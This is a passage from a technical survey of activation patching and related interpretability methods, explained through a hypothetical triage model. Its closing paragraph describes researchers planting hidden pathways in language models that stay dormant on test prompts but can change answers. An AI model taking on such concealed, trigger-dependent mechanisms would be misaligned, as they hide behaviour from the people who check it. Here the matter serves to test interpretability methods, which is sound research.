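Wu and colleagues tested this by changing how the method calculates scores. The standard approach moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps, averages the slopes at those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Their version multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 1.8 while the slope is 1, then by 0.2 while the slope is 5. The standard score is 2 × 3 = 6, but theirs is 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.8, which is how much the activation's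 rise changes the output.

Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The new scores gave circuits that overlapped more than those from the standard scores, or about as much. At least some of the instability therefore comes from the estimates rather than the model.

They had less success with changes in wording. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences written from several templates, and in GPT-2 small the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no overlap. This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.80 between paraphrases that Méloux and colleagues report, perhaps because they averaged over a dataset before building each circuit, which can hide differences between sentences. For triage, a circuit found on full sentences may not apply to a nurse's abbreviated notes, and only a test on such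 notes would show whether it does.

### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits can overlap little even when the model works the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used prompts with rare words, common words, or words of intermediate frequency, and repeated each extraction three times with new prompts.

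The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words, but connections that appeared only in one group's circuit also helped with the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word inputs also indicated that the model represented both in the same way.

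Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules. Their method detected this difference. They report that the method had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could miss anything smaller.

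They recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This takes a lot of compute with their method, which patches connections one after another. Extracting the whole set of circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited the number of repeats. Bootstrapping the average effect of a fixed component takes almost no compute by comparison, because the researcher can save the effect for each prompt and resample those values.

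A developer who tests one named group of heads needs a reliable average effect for that group, not a stable circuit. Stability matters when she claims to have found *the* components through which symptoms affect the label, or wants to show that no other components carry that effect.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

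A patching sweep can lead to the same mistake. Testing 28 layers at 20 positions makes 560 comparisons. If none of these sites had any effect on average, and the researcher accepted any result with less than a 1 in 20 (0.05) chance of arising by luck, about 28 sites would appear to matter. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.00009.

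*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard wrote with another colleague, argues that researchers need to go further. They should run the same analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question and check whether it produces a similar result. For a neural network, such a system is easy to build by keeping the architecture and replacing the trained weights with random ones. If the researcher does this $B$ times, the probability of a result at least as strong arising without the mechanism is estimated by

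$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random systems scoring at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If 20 random systems all score lower than the real model, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough to support one claim fixed in advance at the 0.05 threshold. Testing 560 sites with a Bonferroni correction would require more than 11,000 random systems. The researcher can use fewer by recording only the largest effect anywhere in each random system and comparing the real model's effects with those maxima.

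The paper's experiments apply the test to probes. On film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, but they were not distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Random layers apparently preserve enough information about input words like "terrible" for a probe to detect sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

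The paper doesn't apply the test to activation patching, but part of the outcome is predictable. A random network would reproduce the two regions of a patching map that appear by construction, the changed word at the start and the final position at the end. Comparing its map with the trained network's would show which of the remaining regions depend on training.

### Random components

Comparison with random weights is a weak test of a claim about particular heads. A stricter test keeps the trained model and patches random components. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) does this for a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small, again with sentences about John and Mary. The average logit difference was 3.55 in the full model and −3.55 with every head corrupted. With only the circuit's heads left intact, it was 3.62. With the same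 number of random heads from outside the circuit left intact, it averaged −1.97 over 100 sets.

The circuit has a recovery score of 1.01, well above the 0.22 for the random sets. Without that comparison, a researcher might mistake a group of heads that scores 0.2 for a meaningful finding.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned such comparisons into formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They tested two circuits built into models by design and four discovered in trained transformers, including Wang and colleagues' circuit for John and Mary. For each discovered circuit, they drew 100 random circuits by following random paths from input to output, then checked whether the discovered circuit matched the full model's performance more closely than at least 90% of the random ones.

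All four discovered circuits passed, some even against much larger random circuits. Removing each circuit also did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. But when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer clearly true of the circuit that fills in variable names in Python documentation.

The discovered circuits did worse on stricter tests. None of the four performed equivalently to the full model. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the John and Mary circuit, and about half of those in the circuit that completes years, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model. The circuits built in by design passed every strict test, so the tests can be passed. Beating random components shows that a circuit is special, but not that it is complete or contains only necessary components.

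Random components should also resemble the real ones in everything but their supposed role. Late heads often affect the answer more directly than early ones, so comparing a late head with random heads from all layers makes it look more special than it is. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), a study of models that change a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, draws its random heads from the same layers as the circuit. It uses three random sets, which is enough for a rough baseline, but the smallest probability they can give under the formula above is 1/4.

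### Choosing on one set, testing on another

The same study chose which heads to examine before any of the training runs it reports, which guards against a bias that affects any sweep. Suppose again that none of the 560 sites has a real effect, and that the standard error of each average is 0.05. If the estimates are independent, the largest will be about 0.15, three standard errors above zero. A researcher who picks that site and measures its effect on the same prompts will report an effect that doesn't exist. If the site does have an effect, the reported size will tend to be too large.

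*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which measures activations but doesn't patch them, uses 16 pairs of prompts to choose the direction in a model's activations that best separates, for instance, harmful from harmless content. It then measures the separation on the same 16 pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score was 8.37, which is above its 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The paper attributes this to choosing and scoring the direction on the same sample.

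The remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 70% of their prompts to build circuits, 15% to choose settings, and 15% for the final test. For triage, it would be wise to split the prompts by template and source as well as by patient. Otherwise, the test prompts may share wording with the search prompts, and an effect that depends on that wording will pass the test.

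### How many are enough?

The number of runs and examples needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares patching results from 50 and 100 pairs of inputs. The effect at the strongest layer changed by a median of 0.010. Five of 119 comparisons differed at the 0.05 level, about as many as expected by chance. For strong effects at a known site, 50 pairs can be enough, and doubling the number only narrows the confidence intervals.

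Small effects need far more examples. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests for biases in models' decisions by editing the input, without patching. The 52 biases it reports changed decisions by 3.4 percentage points on average. Even with 766 to 2,500 pairs per bias, the 95% intervals were 5.7 points wide on average, and 17 of the 52 intervals included zero.

The developer's two claims about the triage model therefore need different numbers of examples. If replacing the representation of the complaint flips most labels, a few dozen varied descriptions are enough to show it. Her claim that replacing the representation of sex flips fewer than 5% of labels needs more. If no labels flip across 20 descriptions, the 95% interval still extends to about 17%. With 500 descriptions, 15 flips (3%) would put the top of the interval just under 5%, but 20 flips (4%) would put it at about 6%, so she could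 not yet make the claim.

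## How can a single named feature be tested?

Even a precise patching average measures the effect of a component, not of the single feature in the developer's claim. Suppose that restoring the residual stream at layer 15 closes an average of 70% of the gap across 500 pairs of descriptions. The researcher then knows that layer 15 matters, but not which feature matters there. The 3,584 numbers at each position may encode the patient's age, sex and complaint together, and patching them all transfers everything that differs between the two runs.

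Pairs that differ only in the patient's sex partly isolate its effect. By layer 15, the model may have inferred other things from the word "man", such as a higher risk of heart disease or a more likely diagnosis, and the patch copies those inferences too. Wong's headache cases left the same ambiguity. To separate sex from these inferences, the researcher has to change only one part of an activation.

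### Patching along one direction

Models often seem to represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, then $v^{\mathsf T}h$ is the position of activation $h$ along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch as

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v^{\mathsf T}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\mathsf T}h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

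The researcher changes the base run, using a value from the source run. To patch a subspace of several directions, she adds $VV^{\mathsf T}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$ to the base activation $h_{\text{base}}$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

In an invented layer with two neurons, sex lies along (0.6, 0.8), with men at 1 and women at −1. The severity of the complaint lies along (0.8, −0.6), with chest pressure at 5 and a mild headache at 0. The logit difference for "urgent" is the severity position, plus 0.2 times the sex position, minus 1. The source is a man with chest pressure and the base is a woman with a mild headache.

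| State | Activation | Sex | Severity | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (4.6, −2.2) | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Base | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Base with the first neuron replaced | (4.6, −0.8) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Base with the sex direction replaced | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

For the last row, the researcher adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation. Patching the whole layer would raise the logit difference by 5.4, but the sex feature accounts for only 0.4 of that. Replacing the first neuron's activation changes both features because both feature directions include that neuron.

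The patch tests sex alone only if the sex and severity directions are perpendicular. If later layers read severity along a direction whose cosine with the sex direction is 0.3, moving the activation 2 units along the sex direction also moves severity by 0.6.

### Learning the direction from examples

In a real model, nobody knows the direction beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the direction from pairs of inputs.

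The researcher first writes down a simple causal account of the task, for instance that the label depends on severity and on nothing else. She then picks a base and a source and works out what the model should answer if it took severity from the source and everything else from the base. With a mild headache as the base and chest pressure as the source, the target is "urgent". The patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = R^{\mathsf T}\big(M R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - M) R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

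where $R$ rotates the activation and $M$ keeps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$ this is the one-direction patch again. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the patched model gives the target answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher has to find a suitable $k$ by trial, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size as well. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches after which the model gives the target answer.

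Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. In the first layer, they found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with an accuracy of 1.00. The best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60, where chance is 0.50. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, but the gap is large.

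A subspace can behave like a named feature without storing it. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace of a fine-tuned BERT model that behaved perfectly as a representation of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They could then split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The model had stored the words, not the relation the researchers had used to describe the subspace. A subspace that behaves like "dangerous complaint" in the triage model might likewise hold only the words of the complaint.

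A flexible search can also find structure that training did not create. On a network with random weights, DAS stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues take this as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The result seems at least as much a reason to repeat the random-weights check on any large layer.

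DAS fits the developer's claim about symptoms better than her claim about sex. If changing the patient's sex hardly affects the urgency label, DAS has almost nothing to learn from. The researcher could instead train the direction on an output that has to depend on sex, such as the pronoun in a written summary, and then measure how patching that direction affects the urgency label. The model might still represent sex separately for pronouns and for urgency, so a null result from one direction wouldn't show that urgency is independent of sex.

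### A patch through a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the sum of these values weighted by 0, 2 and 1, respectively. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

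1. The first neuron differs between the runs (1 and 5), but the output ignores it. It is *causally disconnected*.
2. The second neuron would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. It is *dormant*.
3. The researcher patches along the direction halfway between these two neurons, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along it, entirely because of the first neuron.
4. The patch adds that difference along the whole direction, which puts 2 into each of the first two neurons. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
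5. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5.

The third neuron, which normally carries the signal, is still at 1. The patch copied the difference from a neuron that has no effect into one that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP blocks in real transformers have many directions that make this possible. Each block in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on anything later. They used DAS to look for the direction that represents which name comes first in sentences about John and Mary. They searched layer 8 twice, once in the residual stream and once in the MLP neurons, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. For the residual stream, this was the part that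 the three name-mover heads don't read.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

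A fall of 100% would leave the two names tied. In the MLP, patching one direction had a far larger effect than patching all the neurons together, but removing its disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues tested on names and sentence templates that the search had not seen, so overfitting doesn't explain the contrast. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

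The same mechanism could explain the puzzle Hase and colleagues left about editing facts. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL has nearly the same effect as a close relative of the one-direction patch, and that this intervention failed without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

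### Is it an illusion?

Several of the researchers behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept that such directions exist but deny that they are illusions. They argue that the activations of a working network naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. A test that removes this part may reject a good explanation.

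Wu, Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the copying network. They take the direction of the third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues call faithful, and keep only the part connected to the output. The patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. This weakens their counterexample, because rescaling the vector to length 1 brings the output back to 5. With the same correction, however, the direction through the dormant neuron also gives 5. With only one output, the connected part of every direction lies along the same line, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. The test has more room to distinguish directions in GPT-2, where the connected part has 768 dimensions.

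Wu, Geiger and colleagues also dispute the size of the MLP effect. They obtained almost the same accuracies, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and regard the 4% as a sign that the search failed. They point out that a fall of about 50% in logit difference can be trivial if the model was only 50.5% confident to begin with, but GPT-2 small usually favours the right name by a wide margin. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably flip the answer.

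The criticism of the fact-recall experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted that way might only push the model towards one particular answer.

To define "illusion," both groups must decide what the real parts of a network are. Makelov and colleagues concede that the copying network can be rotated so that the suspicious direction looks faithful, and that the MLP might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They consider such subspaces unlikely because the directions appear even with random weights. They treat MLP blocks and attention heads as natural units because the two have different functions.

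Their practical warning still holds after the reply. A learned direction that changes the answer is not enough to show that the model ordinarily uses it, and a direction is suspect if patching it has a much larger effect than patching its whole component. The reply is also right that failing the removal test doesn't prove a direction spurious, and that researchers should learn directions from many examples and test them on new ones. For the triage model, both arguments are reasons to search the residual stream, through which all information between layers has to pass.

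### Changing one autoencoder latent

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate directions at once, without the researcher naming a feature first. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call these *latents*, which avoids confusing them with features of the input. The autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

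where $f_i(x)$ is how active latent $i$ is, $d_i$ is its *decoder direction* and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $f_i$ are zero on any one input. To set one latent to a new value, the researcher adds its change times its decoder direction:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + \big(f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

Suppose a latent for "male patient" has a value of 3 in the man's description and 0 in the woman's. A researcher subtracts $3d_i$, where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, from the activation in the man's run. Editing the original activation $x$ instead of the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The edit also works on image models, including those used on chest X-rays.

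The test measures reliance on sex only if the latent stands for sex and no other latent does. Leask and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 (43%), including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the autoencoder half its size. Lin and Liu (2026) give this share as about a third in *Position*, a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller autoencoder cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it lacked.

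A larger dictionary may be more complete, but it also merges concepts. Autoencoders are trained to use few latents at a time, and a single latent for "blue square" uses fewer than separate ones for "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a large one, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as science, Germany and famous people. A triage dictionary might similarly contain "middle-aged man with heart trouble" and no latent for "man". Removing that latent would change the complaint along with the sex. Even if there were a separate "man" latent, removing it could leave sex intact in dozens of merged ones.

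The evidence comes from two fairly small models and concerns the dictionaries' contents more than the effects of patching them. Two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of their latents, so the results are not arbitrary, though they depend on the chosen dictionary size.

### When the label on a latent is wrong

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to describe by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions from examples of text on which the latents are active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) tested how far these descriptions can be trusted. It used Llama 3.1 8B and public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer to repeat well-known experiments by Anthropic.

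The basic results held up. A latent described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other latents were less well behaved:

- One described as "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote around the word, using "casket" instead.
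- One described as concerning hazards and influential experiences was active on any "exposure", including a photographer's.
- One described as concerning wine and coffee was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone.
- One described as concerning climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Layer 18 alone had five coffee latents. Ronge and colleagues chose a group of ten terms to fit each latent's description, and the latent with the matching description responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. The effect of steering also depended on its strength. Slightly amplifying a tennis latent changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at double that strength.

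Ronge and colleagues picked these examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. Some of their interventions are far stronger than a patch. They define the steering coefficient so that −1 switches a latent off, so the −20 they used on the coffin latent pushes it well below zero, to a value that no input can produce. A reliance test should set the latent to values it has on matched descriptions. Weaker edits wouldn't solve the labelling problem. If a latent described as "male patient" is really active on the letters "man", it will also be active on "management", and a hospital could draw the wrong conclusion from removing it.

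### Testing neurons instead

In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that much of this machinery may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contends that neurons only seemed to mix unrelated concepts, largely because of flaws in early architectures and tools. After improving the architecture of an old image model without changing its size or training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

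He examined the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An apparent second function is often an outgrowth of the first. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95%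 accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

A developer's claim would be easier to test if the named feature were a single neuron. The model computes a neuron's activation directly, so there is no reconstruction error, and no search for a direction that could combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

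The case is still incomplete. Cammarata calls the essay informal and the audit preliminary, and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single role. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles. Their 95% accuracy was measured against random text, which is an easy comparison. The description "coffee" would pass this test even if the neuron also fired on "coffin", because random text rarely mentions coffins.

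Several neurons can share the same function, even if each has no other. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons accounted for most of the effect on true-or-false answers. In the network that compares pairs of objects, no group of whole neurons came close to matching the learned subspace, but that network had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so the result may not apply to large models. If forty neurons in the triage model respond to male patients, switching off only the one that responds most clearly is a very weak test of whether the model relies on the patient's sex. The researcher would have to find all forty and patch them at the same time, and could then check whether the result agrees with that for a direction learned by DAS.

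### Making the test specific

Whichever unit the researcher patches, she needs to know whether the effect is specific to sex. Suppose that replacing the sex direction in 500 descriptions shifts the logit difference for urgency by 0.2 on average, ignoring sign. Any equally large change to the model's activations might shift it by as much.

She can compare it with random latents from the same layer that are active on the same descriptions, scaled to move the activation by the same distance. Random directions are a weaker control, because in a space of 3,584 dimensions most of them barely overlap with the directions that later layers use.

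She should also repeat the whole procedure for a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the visit. This is especially useful with DAS. If DAS finds a "day of the week" direction that shifts urgency just as much, the search itself probably produced the effect.

The remaining control is to measure other outputs. A patch that changes only the patient's sex should change the pronoun in the model's summary but not the complaint it reports. Leask and colleagues use a benchmark score built on the same idea:

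$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_{ij}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_{ij})$$

Here $A_{ij}$ measures how removing the latents for class $i$ affects a probe that classifies class $j$, so the score is high when each removal affects only the probe for its own class. A high score shows only that the removal was selective. To test whether the model relies on the latents, the researcher can replace the probes with the model's own outputs.

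With invented average shifts in logit difference, again ignoring sign, the results might look like this:

| Change | Pronoun | Urgency | Complaint reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex direction | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random latents, same size | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Day of the visit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Severity direction | 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The sex patch worked, since the pronoun changed, but it changed urgency no more than random latents did. This supports the developer's negative claim for these descriptions. If the pronoun had shifted by only 0.3, the same 0.2 shift in urgency would not support the claim, because the patch would probably not have changed the patient's sex. The severity direction has a large effect on urgency, but it also changes which complaint the model reports, so the researcher can't yet say whether it represents severity or just the words "chest pressure".

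## When does a clear patching result mislead?

The controls for the sex and severity directions rely on the rest of the network working as usual when a researcher changes one part, but often it doesn't. Later components can compensate for what she removed, so a feature that the model uses seems to have no effect. A patch can also create an internal state that no real description would produce, and the model may then reach the expected answer through a mechanism it never ordinarily uses.

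### Compensation by later layers

In the John and Mary task, Wang and colleagues found what they called *backup name-mover heads*, attention heads that do little in the intact model but start copying the right name when the name-mover heads are disabled. Removing the name-mover heads therefore does less damage than their ordinary contribution would suggest.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer and MLP block, they compared the *direct effect* and the *total effect* on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the researchers replace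 the layer's output with one from another prompt and recompute all the later layers.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because removing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

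At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Nearly all the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks subtracting less, so the word "backup" is slightly misleading.

Suppose a head in the triage model adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 4.0. If we remove the head and later layers restore 70% of the loss, the difference falls only to 3.4. The head then appears to supply 15% of the difference, although it supplies half in the intact model.

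Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails.

Their evidence comes from whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, using general training text. They also found repair, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of the repair came from the rescaling step before the final logits. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, rescaling enlarges what is left,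 even if no other component does what the head did.

A researcher can detect compensation by removing a head in two runs, one as usual and one with all later components frozen at their original values. If the removal does much more damage in the frozen run, later layers were compensating in the usual one. Compensation matters for the developer's claim about the patient's sex because a hospital runs the intact model. If a head in that model passes on the patient's sex and this changes the urgency score, the label depends on sex, even if other heads would have compensated for its removal.

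### A patch that covers too little

A patch can also miss a feature because it covers too few positions. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied why vision-language models shown a blue banana sometimes call it yellow. They ran nine models on 100 pictures with altered colours and copied in activations from runs on the ordinary versions. They did this at the layer where the final token's state, if decoded early, first favours "blue".

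Replacing only the state at the final token changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0–1% of cases, while replacing the states at every position changed it in 60–84%.

The higher figure is guaranteed by the experiment's design. Once every position holds the yellow banana's state, the model computes its next word exactly as if it had seen the yellow banana. The figure therefore doesn't prove that this layer drives the answer, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take it as proof. Patching only part of the sequence is more informative. Replacing only the image tokens flipped 51–84% of answers, compared with 0–2% for only the text tokens. At this layer, the colour was evidently still stored at the image positions, where later layers could read it regardless of what the final token contained.

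Patching the final token must work in a vision-language model if the patch is made at a late enough layer, as patching the CLS token did in Huang and Chang's counting model. The paper's conclusion that it doesn't work in these models is therefore too broad. But a researcher who had patched only the final token at this layer would have wrongly concluded that the layer plays no part in judging colour.

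Finding no effect at one position doesn't show that the model ignores the patient's sex, because a triage description may have "man" at the start and "his" near the end. Patching several positions together covers more, and patching all of them amounts to editing the description. The patches have missed something if swapping "man" for "woman" in the text changes the logit difference but no internal patch does.

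### States that never occur in ordinary use

False positives arise when a patch takes the model off-distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens easily. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching neurons separately will eventually produce points outside the ordinary activations for almost any shape except a box aligned with the neurons.

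When a model triages patients, patching the sex direction from a man's run into a pregnant woman's run would create activations that represent a pregnant man. The way later layers respond to those activations may be weak evidence of how the model treats men.

Grant and colleagues also compared patched and ordinary states in real models, using sparse autoencoder reconstructions, DAS and *mean-difference patching*, which adds the average difference between two groups of inputs to an activation. All three methods produced states that differed measurably from ordinary ones. The difference is harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore. It is harmful, and the paper calls it "pernicious", if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate.

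They illustrate the harmful case with a small network. It takes four numbers $(a, b, c, d)$ and computes three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d)$$

The score is the sum of the units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two possible inputs. The patch adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B inputs.

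| State | Activation | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, input 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, input 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, input 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, input 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, input 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both inputs. On input 2 it works through $u_1$, which the network does use to recognise class A, but on input 1 it works only through $u_3$, which is zero for every ordinary input. Someone who looked only at the scores would count both results as confirmation. Makelov and colleagues' dormant route is similar.

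Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search (DAS) that pulls patched states closer to ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the states closer without lowering accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

### How often does the wrong route produce the right answer?

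We can't answer this with the toy network, and in a real model nobody knows which successful patches are genuine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer when a patch pushed the model outside its usual range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them.

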